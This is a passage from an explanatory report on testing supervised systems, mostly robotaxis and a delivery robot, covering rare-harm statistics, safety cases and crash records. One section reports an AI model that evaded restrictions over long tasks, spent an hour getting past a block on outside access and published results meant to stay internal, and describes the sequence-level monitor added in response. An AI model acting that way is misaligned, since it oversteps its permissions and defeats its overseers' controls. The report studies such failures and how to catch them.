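The agent's next steps are less certain, because a language model can respond differently each time. It might recover the files from a backup, for example. The evaluator can therefore continue the run from the same moment many times, as Andon Labs did with its radio station. If the agent recovers the files in 14 of 20 runs, the blocked deletion had roughly a 30% chance of causing lasting damage, and the evaluator can add 0.3 to the count of harmful actions instead of 0 or 1.

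This stops working when an action would have reached people or services outside the copy. Suppose the supervisor blocks an email that offers a customer a refund the company doesn't owe. The evaluator can read the email, but can only guess whether the customer would have accepted, told her friends or pointed out the mistake. Another language model can play the customer, but each invented reply affects everything that follows. If each simulated step has a 95% chance of being realistic, the chance that every step is realistic is 90% for a sequence of two steps and 36% for a sequence of 20.

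For blocked actions of this kind, judging the action itself is safer than predicting its consequences. A company can decide in advance to count any attempt to promise money without authority as harmful, however the customer might have responded. That makes the count reproducible, though it will include some attempts that would have caused no harm.

Examining each intervention separately doesn't show how an agent would handle its own uncorrected mistakes in a long task. Whenever a supervisor corrects an agent, its next step starts from a sound position. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of steps and the supervisor fixes each one immediately. The 10% rate then measures only how often the agent goes wrong when everything so far is right. Without the supervisor, about 61% of ten-step tasks would contain a mistake before the last step, and the agent would have to continue with damaged files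 or false information, which it rarely encountered during the test. Its error rate could then be much higher than 10%, as it was for the steering models whose small errors added up. To measure that rate, the evaluator has to leave some mistakes uncorrected in an isolated copy and let the agent finish the task.

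## How much testing is enough for rare harms

An evaluator may examine every intervention in a supervised test and conclude that the system took no harmful action. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases the test covered, because a system that harms one person in 1,000 will usually handle 100 cases without harming anyone.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of a harmful event. The probability that no such event occurs in the whole test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

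$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the approximation is good once *n* is above about 30. After 100 consultations with no harmful event, the limit is 2.95%. Google's 100 AMIE chats had no stops, which is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about three per 100. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 consultations without a harmful event, and one in a million would take three million.

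The formula gives too low a limit if the trials aren't independent. If the 100 consultations came from ten patients with ten each, and the system's mistakes depended mainly on the patient, the test would be closer to ten independent trials than to 100. The formula is also valid only if someone notices every harmful event. If reviewers notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

Good systems often fail a test that allows no harmful events. A system whose true rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of at least one event in a test of the minimum length. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance how far they would extend the test after an event. If they plan from the start to allow one event, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, or 6.3 if they allow two.

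### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

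| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an event to show that the car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A developer can therefore test for crashes and injuries in a few million miles, but not for deaths. Measuring the death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. If the car were as deadly as human drivers, estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

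CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) reported that Waymo had driven 96 million miles with passengers and called this far too few to draw conclusions about deaths. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have a 35% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

The average driver may also be the wrong comparison. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) notes that human crash rates vary widely with conditions and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline. If people driving on the same streets had half the national death rate, the developer would need 550 million miles instead of 275 million.

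### Software updates

The RAND calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that each software update could invalidate the earlier miles, and updates might come every week. RAND's 100 cars would cover about 420,000 miles in a week. If the count restarted with each weekly update, a week without a death would not rule out a death rate about 650 times the human average.

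Counting all the miles together has the opposite fault, because an update that improves lane-keeping could make the car worse at junctions. The same problem arises with AMIE's two versions, which had about 50 chats each, so the limit for either one alone is about 6%.

Strigini (2025), a software reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, agreed in the same discussion that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but defended the calculation. A company that has driven too few miles to support its claim when all of them are counted will still have too few when some are excluded.

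### Conversations and supervisors

Replaying old conversations costs much less than driving, but the required sample size is calculated in the same way. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need 30 million conversations, or 60 million if the audit detects only half of such failures. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce this failure about ten times a day.

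Williams and colleagues say coverage depends partly on sample size and partly on how well the audit works. Before looking at GPT-5.4's live results, they set a threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. A behaviour occurring at that rate would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies.

Testers also need to plant many faults to measure how reliably a supervisor catches harmful actions. To show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 95% of them, she has to catch 59 out of 59, because a supervisor with a catch rate of exactly 95% would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching them all. If the tester plans to allow one miss, she has to catch 92 out of 93. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence and no misses, she has to catch 299 out of 299.

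Even a supervisor whose true catch rate is 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 faults. The test takes 59 shifts if the hospital plants one fault per shift to keep faults realistically rare. The hospital could finish sooner by spreading the faults over ten nurses, but it would measure only their average catch rate and might miss one nurse who is much worse than the others.

### Near-misses as substitutes

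Near-misses happen far more often than deaths, so evaluators can learn from them sooner. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) recommends investigating every near-miss and correcting its cause, which can build confidence sooner than waiting for serious harms. The blog Driverless Future challenges RAND's conclusion, arguing that rates of minor and fatal crashes are correlated and that ignoring this is the largest flaw in the statistical argument. Counting unreported crashes, it calculates that 745,000 accident-free miles would show that a car is as reliable as human drivers.

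This substitution works only if the ratio of deaths to minor events is known for the automated car. The human ratio is a poor guide, because people and software fail for different reasons. Kalra and Paddock report that drunkenness is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the US, and this cause doesn't apply to software. But an automated car could also brake perfectly in ordinary traffic and fail to recognise an overturned lorry, and so have few minor crashes but some terrible ones. If its injury rate matched the human rate but its injuries were three times as likely to be fatal, it would kill three times as many people.

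Counting near-misses is meant to let evaluators estimate the risk of deaths without waiting for them to happen. Evaluators can check whether near-misses and serious crashes have the same causes, but they can't measure the ratio of near-misses to deaths until there are enough deaths to count. Near-misses are therefore more useful as a warning than as evidence of safety. If a car keeps narrowly missing cyclists, its developer should take it off the road, but an absence of near-misses is much weaker evidence that deaths will be rare.

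### Testing more of the dangerous cases

Most miles are uneventful, so evaluators can save time by testing mainly the dangerous moments and correcting for how often they occur. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. A simulator runs 1,000 randomly chosen cut-ins of this kind, and the car avoids a collision every time. The upper limit on the collision rate is then 3/1,000 per cut-in, or three such collisions per ten million miles. A car on the road would have to drive about ten million miles to encounter 1,000 of these cut-ins.

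Researchers at the University of Michigan developed a method of this type in 2017. According to Mcity, the university's centre for automated vehicles, they analysed 25.2 million miles of real driving. They then focused on two situations, in which the automated car either follows a car with a person at the wheel or has one merge into the lane ahead of it. R&D World reports their claim that 1,000 miles of such testing can replace between 300,000 and 100 million miles of ordinary driving.

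The range is too wide for a developer to convert test miles to road miles with a single ratio. As with weighted scenarios in a simulator, the result covers only the dangers included in the test and is only as accurate as the estimates of how often those dangers occur.

### Crediting earlier evidence

The RAND calculation leaves out anything the developer did before the first mile, such as checking the code or running simulations. Bayesian methods can include this work. They start from a *prior*, a probability based on earlier evidence, and update it with the test results. Strigini and his colleague Bev Littlewood took this approach in 1993, using airliners as an example. They found that flying before certification added almost nothing to confidence in an accident rate below one per billion hours, so most of the confidence had to come from other evidence.

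An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify such a detailed prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to RAND's question. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the death rate is no higher than the limit *p* is at least:

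$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Here *ε* is the death rate the engineers aimed for, which must be below *p*, and *θ* is the prior probability that they achieved it.

In the paper's example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. This is like choosing a design at random from 1,000, of which 900 meet the target. The least favourable assumption is that the other 100 are only just worse than human drivers, because testing would soon expose much deadlier designs.

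Now suppose each design drives 69 million miles. About 893 of the 900 good designs and about 47 of the 100 bad ones have no deaths. A design with no deaths therefore has a 95% probability (893/940) of being good. The assessor has reached 95% with a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles.

The driving raised that confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of it came from the prior. If the evidence justified a prior of 50%, the same clean record would raise confidence to only 68%. With a prior of 10%, reaching 95% would take 476 million miles, far more than in RAND's calculation. Being 90% sure that a new car is 100 times as safe as a human driver is a very strong belief, and the developer has a financial interest in persuading the assessor to hold it.

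Under the paper's assumptions, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The increase is so large because, after a death, the least favourable assumption is that a car which meets its target is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death strongly suggests that the car being tested misses its target.

The same approach can give partial credit for miles driven before a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. The requirement can be higher because she was 90% confident that the old version met a very strict target, but has only the weaker belief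 that the new one is probably no worse.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by overruling a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor who tries to use the data conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

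### Expanding a fleet on the strength of clean miles

Deploying a large automated fleet would soon provide the missing data on rare crashes. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's licensed taxis as an example. The taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015. An automated fleet of the same size could drive about 400 million miles, three times the distance per critical crash, in about five months, but the public would be exposed to its mistakes before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

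Developers therefore often start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that this exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. A fleet with ten times the death rate of human drivers would still have a 58% chance of completing its first five million miles without killing anyone. If the developer relied on that record to drive 50 million more, it could expect five or six deaths.

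Rare situations make early miles even less informative. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving and ten million miles of road tests. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. About 370 of them would be missing from the recordings, but together those 370 would occur once every 270,000 miles. If one encounter in 100 were fatal, these situations alone would cause more than three times as many deaths per mile as human drivers do. The developer would still have about a 70% chance of completing the road tests without a death from any of them.

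Koopman wants developers to base each expansion on the safety case instead of the mileage. He and Wagner accept small pilot deployments if the evidence already gives good reason to expect them to be safe. The developer must then watch for events that contradict the safety case, including near-misses, and respond before anyone is hurt. Under this approach, a car's failure to detect a cyclist disproves a claim in its safety case even if the cyclist is unharmed.

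The best reply comes from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They agree that clean miles can't prove a car safe for its whole life, but argue that they can justify a limited next step. The size of that step depends on the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. To be 95% confident of no accident caused by the system during the next step, a developer needs the following priors:

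| Length of the next step compared with past accident-free operation | Required prior probability of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| Five times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

With a prior of 92%, a developer that has driven one million accident-free miles can therefore drive another five million. The limit applies to the whole fleet, so adding cars uses it up faster. If the developer adds cars at a constant rate, a year without an accident justifies only about another year and a half of operation, compared with five years for a fleet of fixed size.

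This method answers part of Koopman's objection because it replaces an impression that things are going well with a stated limit on the risk. If the 92% prior is right, the chance that the system ever causes an accident is at most 8%, however long it operates. But the method doesn't make a faulty car less dangerous, and the people who share the road with it haven't agreed to take that risk.

It also depends on the prior, which has to come from the kind of evidence Koopman wants in the safety case. Bishop and colleagues think a high probability of having no dangerous fault is plausible for simple vehicles in places like mines, but not for cars that use machine learning on public roads. For those cars, they recommend this calculation only for an early period of testing. After a software update, the earlier miles count only if the developer can show that the change didn't make the car less safe.

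A single accident wipes out the confidence the method has built up, so the developer and the regulator need to agree beforehand on what happens after one. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), would let a regulator return a company to an earlier stage of deployment.

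## Deciding whether the supervisor can be removed

No single test can show that a system is safe without its supervisor, so a safety case combines the results of several tests. It splits the claim that the system can be deployed unsupervised into smaller claims, each of which a test can support or refute.

Waymo describes a process of this kind on its safety page. Before each release, the company checks new software against acceptance criteria covering the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations. After the release, it uses the cars' crash record to check whether the process works.

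### Claims and the results that defeat them

Suppose a company wants to remove the attendant who walks behind its delivery robot. The company claims that in daylight on one town's pavements, the robot will injure at most one person per 100,000 deliveries. Before testing, it lists the smaller claims this depends on, with a test for each and the result that would refute that claim.

| Claim | Test | Result that defeats it |
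|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people and vehicles near it | Silent trial: a person steers while the software records what it detects | It misses more than one person in 10,000 |
| It crosses roads without a collision | Simulation, with braking distances checked on a closed track | More than one collision per million crossings, or longer braking distances on the track than in the simulator |
| A remote operator can stop it if it malfunctions | Planted faults on a closed track | The operator misses any of 59 faults |
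| The company has thought of every serious danger | Live supervised test | The attendant prevents a harm that the other claims don't cover |

Stating in advance which results would defeat the claim makes it harder to explain away a bad one. The limits for individual dangers also can't add up to more than the overall claim allows. If the claim allows one injury per 100,000 deliveries and each delivery includes four crossings, a limit of one collision per million crossings allows 0.4 collisions per 100,000 deliveries. Counting each collision as one injury, that leaves 0.6 injuries for all other dangers combined.

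The hardest claim to support is that the list is complete. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes. The one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off, which no test of the driving software would have predicted.

### A robot that blocked the kerb

In simulation, the robot completes three million crossings without a collision, so we can be 95% confident that its simulated collision rate is below one per million crossings. It also passes the silent trial and the test of the remote operator. Attendants then walk behind it for 2,000 deliveries and step in 40 times. In 28 cases the robot was stuck, which delayed the groceries but endangered nobody. In the other 12, it had stopped on a dropped kerb to wait for a gap in the traffic and was blocking someone with a wheelchair or pushchair from leaving the road. The attendants pulled it back each time, and nobody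 was hurt.

The simulation result may still be right, since the robot hit nobody in either test. But every simulated pedestrian could step around the robot, so running more crossings would never have revealed the problem. Twelve cases in 2,000 deliveries equals 600 per 100,000. If even one in 100 of those cases led to an injury with no attendant present, the robot would injure six people per 100,000 deliveries, six times the limit.

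The attendant therefore stays. The company reprograms the robot to wait a metre back from the ramp and adds a claim that the robot blocks a dropped kerb in at most one delivery in 2,000. If one in 100 of these blockages causes an injury, there would be at most 0.5 injuries per 100,000 deliveries, which is within the remaining 0.6.

The next test starts in the simulator, where engineers recreate the 12 cases with a person who needs the ramp. They also repeat the three million crossings, because a parked van might hide an approaching car from the robot's new waiting place. If both results are good, attendants follow the robot for another 6,000 deliveries, because supporting the new claim takes that many without a single block. They record each block as soon as it begins, so it is on record even if they then pull the robot back.

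### Conflicting results

Suppose the reprogrammed robot blocks no kerbs in simulation but blocks five in its next 1,000 live deliveries. The company should look for the cause in this order:

1. Check the data and software. The live robots may have been running last week's version, or the attendants may have counted any stop near a kerb. The kidney model that failed because of an image format had a fault of this type.
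2. Compare the operating conditions. All five blocks may have happened on a street with a narrower pavement than any in the simulator. Engineers can add that street and rerun the test.
3. Look for effects of the supervisor. The robot may treat an attendant close behind it as an obstacle and refuse to reverse off the ramp. Asking attendants to walk further back would show this.
4. Calculate the role of chance. If the robot met the limit of one block in 2,000, five or more in 1,000 deliveries would happen only about once in 6,000 such tests.

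Chance is the last explanation to check because the calculation assumes that both tests measured the same thing. If they didn't, a tiny p-value shows only that the results differ, perhaps because the tests used different software versions or counting rules. If the company still can't explain the conflict, it should act on the worse result and design a new test for which the remaining explanations predict different outcomes.

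Agreement between tests can also be misleading. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is too dangerous. A safe system always passes a test, and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 3%. A second pass reduces it to about 1% if the tests miss dangers for unrelated reasons. If both tests use the same simulated pedestrians, who can all step around a robot, the second pass may add nothing, leaving the chance at about 3%.

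### Removing supervision in steps

A developer can remove supervision gradually, so that a mistake in the safety case harms fewer people. The usual steps are to:

- start with the places, hours and weather that the tests covered best;
- move the supervisor out of the vehicle, to a following car or a remote desk, before removing her;
- carry employees before the public;
- run a few vehicles before running hundreds;
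- limit what the system can do, for instance by capping a car's speed or letting a software agent read files but not delete them.

A speed limit is particularly effective because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking from 45 mph takes over three times as much road as braking from 25 mph. Using employees as the first passengers is a weaker protection. They know what they have agreed to and can report problems, but this doesn't protect cyclists outside the car.

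The developer also needs rules for when to bring the supervisor back. The robot company might restore attendants across the town after any injury, or on one street after two blocked kerbs in a week. To follow these rules, it would have to keep enough trained attendants available.

Someone outside the company should be able to see the data behind the triggers. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a federal order issued because Cruise hadn't fully reported the crash. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations in October 2023. A regulator can also narrow a service's operating conditions without ending it, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

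### Three robotaxi programmes

The programme run by Uber, the software company Nuro and the carmaker Lucid has followed most of these steps. In October 2025, people were still driving the cars manually, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that tests with a driver behind the wheel began that December. By April 2026, some Uber employees could book automated rides with a safety operator, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*.

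On 24 November 2026, the companies announced driverless tests on public roads. Employees will be the first passengers. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for a public launch, which the companies had earlier planned for the end of 2026. Nuro told Axios that it needed to refine the product and complete its final permits.

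Nuro's evidence comes from road tests, large-scale simulation and runs on a closed course in Las Vegas, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). On the course, empty cars dealt with crossing pedestrians and road users who failed to give way. This is a sensible mix of methods, but to judge the decision to remove the safety operator, an outsider would also need to know which results would have ruled it out.

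| | Waymo | Tesla in Austin | Uber, Nuro and Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Public driverless service in several US cities | Public rides with no monitor in the car since early 2026 | Driverless tests since November 2026, with no public rides yet |
| How it expanded | From 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024, with new cities added | Removed the monitor from the car in one city first | Manual driving, then a safety operator, then employee passengers, then an empty driver's seat |
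| Known human role | Remote staff answer the car's requests for help | A second car reportedly followed, in a role nobody confirmed | Passengers can contact support; Houston cars still have safety operators |

Tesla's removal of safety drivers is the hardest step to classify. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a video in which an observer points out a car behind the robotaxi and guesses that Tesla is using it for validation. If someone in that car could stop the robotaxi in time, the rides were still supervised. Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla's Robotaxis* (2026) reports that by November Tesla had also announced rides in Dallas in its purpose-built Cybercab.

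### Following cars and remote operators

A supervisor following a robotaxi can deal with slow problems, such as when the car has stopped across a junction or is heading for a flooded street. She is much less useful in an emergency, because the robotaxi may block her view of a pedestrian in front of it.

A remote operator can see through the car's cameras, but the video takes time to arrive. At 35 mph, the car travels almost eight metres during a half-second delay. In the earlier example of the parked lorry, the safety driver stopped with two metres to spare, so a remote operator who reacted equally fast would have hit the lorry.

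A following car can also make the robotaxi look safer than it is. Other drivers often hit driverless cars from behind, and they can't easily do so while a supervisor's car is directly behind the robotaxi. An evaluator should therefore report miles with a following car separately, even if nobody in it intervenes.

Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, can give a car information when it asks for help with an unusual situation, but the car continues to do the driving. They can't be relied on to prevent a crash that the car hasn't anticipated, though their answers may help it avoid others. Waymo's crash record is therefore evidence of how safe the cars are with this help available. Such help is hard to study because federal crash reports don't distinguish advice from remote driving.

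### Permits in California and Texas

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for each stage from supervised testing to commercial deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits for passenger service.

S&P Global's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* reports that in May 2026 Nuro received the commission's Drivered Pilot Permit, which let it carry passengers with a safety driver. It also got the DMV's permit for driverless testing, which Electrek says covers two counties at up to 45 mph, day or night. Nuro began in four neighbouring cities. EVMagz explained at the time that the two permits did not allow Nuro to charge fares or to carry passengers without a safety driver.

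Texas has fewer approval stages than California. A company needs no state permit to test with a driver. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, it needs the state's authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The company certifies that it meets the law's conditions, including that the car can bring itself to a safe stop if its system fails, and the state can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. Texas requires less evidence than California before each stage and relies more on the company's certification and the state's power to intervene later.

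### The driverless crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same counties. It gives more weight to areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Their preprint covers 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. At the time, companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

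| Type of crash | Analysis | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
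| Non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals for Waymo's own analysis are approximate. They follow from its crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes and the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76%. This is mainly because Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but the same adjustment would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive. Waymo's injury crash rate is much lower than that of human drivers in either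 comparison.

In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers'. They counted two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

Both analyses show an overall fall in injury crashes of just over 80%, but they aren't independent, because both use mileage figures from Waymo and crash reports written by Waymo. Insurance claims are a partly independent check, because other drivers have a reason to file them. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles, though the study also used Waymo's mileage figures.

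Some of the fall in injuries comes from cars being empty. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all US driverless operators, found that 28% of their more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of comparable human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by as much as crashes that injure someone. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from better driving.

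Jang also shows that crash records can easily mislead. If a crash counts as serious whenever any vehicle is towed, reversing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. But operators tow driverless cars that can't resume driving, even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted a crash as serious only if the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes qualified.

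Driverless miles show what happens when nobody takes over, whereas an evaluator of supervised miles has to simulate it. Waymo's simulations of its 2019 takeovers suggested that, without safety drivers, collisions with crossing or turning vehicles would have been almost as common as rear-end collisions. In the driverless record to June 2026, 15 injury crashes were collisions at intersections and 88 were rear-end collisions. Human drivers would have had about 404 at intersections and 169 rear-end. The simulations may still have been right about the 2019 software, because Waymo had years to improve it and the simulations also counted minor contacts, not only injury crashes. But the driverless record is direct evidence that the later cars can handle the situations in which safety drivers used to help most.

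Waymo agrees that it still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer, there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer involvements. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars in the areas studied, which is why the institute's president calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

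### A language model that needed its supervisors back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an AI model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access under monitoring, and the model behaved in ways earlier evaluations hadn't revealed. It often kept looking for a way around restrictions that would usually have made an older model give up and return to the user. In one case it spent an hour getting past a block on outside access, then published results it had been told to share only inside the company.

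OpenAI paused access. Its controls had mostly checked one action at a time, but the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked harmless. The company built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user reviews it.

OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

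The replays were the right first test, but they weren't enough to show that the monitor would catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing the failures it replayed. The kidney team similarly repaired its model using scans from the trial the model had failed. OpenAI also gives no failure rates. Its severity ratings may be too generous, because one action it rated minor was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop, which did no harm only because it timed out.

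When OpenAI restored employees' access to the model, it supervised the model more closely than before. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company also began restoring other work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and that many stayed paused until it could move them to more secure environments. Restoring work piece by piece limits the damage if the assessment of one workload is wrong.

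### Exposing bystanders or delaying a safer system

Keeping a supervisor for too long can lead to avoidable deaths if the system alone would already be safer than the people it replaces. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

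The case for early release depends on the car already being safer, which the developer doesn't yet know when it first removes the supervisor. Pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to the test, share the risk if the developer is wrong. A bad crash can also delay the benefits. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and the Cruise crash in 2023 reduced public confidence and were enough to shut down both programmes.

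Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that a new car will have half as many injury crashes as human drivers and a 20% chance that it will have twice as many. Human drivers would have about 150 injury crashes over 100 million miles, so the car would have about 75 or 300, and the expected number is 120. Releasing a large fleet immediately would therefore prevent 30 injury crashes on average over that distance, but with a 20% chance of causing 150 extra.

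A small fleet is a better choice. Over its first five million miles, the safer car would have about four injury crashes and the more dangerous one about 15. A rule that restores safety drivers after the ninth injury crash would catch the dangerous car 96% of the time and stop the safer one less than 2% of the time. The company loses some time, but the public avoids most of the possible harm. A similar rule wouldn't work for deaths, which are too rare in a small fleet to reveal a dangerous car.

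A car that is safer on average could still shift harm from its passengers to people outside, so regulators should ask for a separate comparison for pedestrians and cyclists before they allow a larger fleet. Waymo's cars have been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with about 65. On those figures, replacing Waymo's current cars with human drivers because of safety concerns would leave pedestrians and cyclists in its cities worse off. A new company can't rely on Waymo's record, so it still has to justify the risk from its own first driverless miles.
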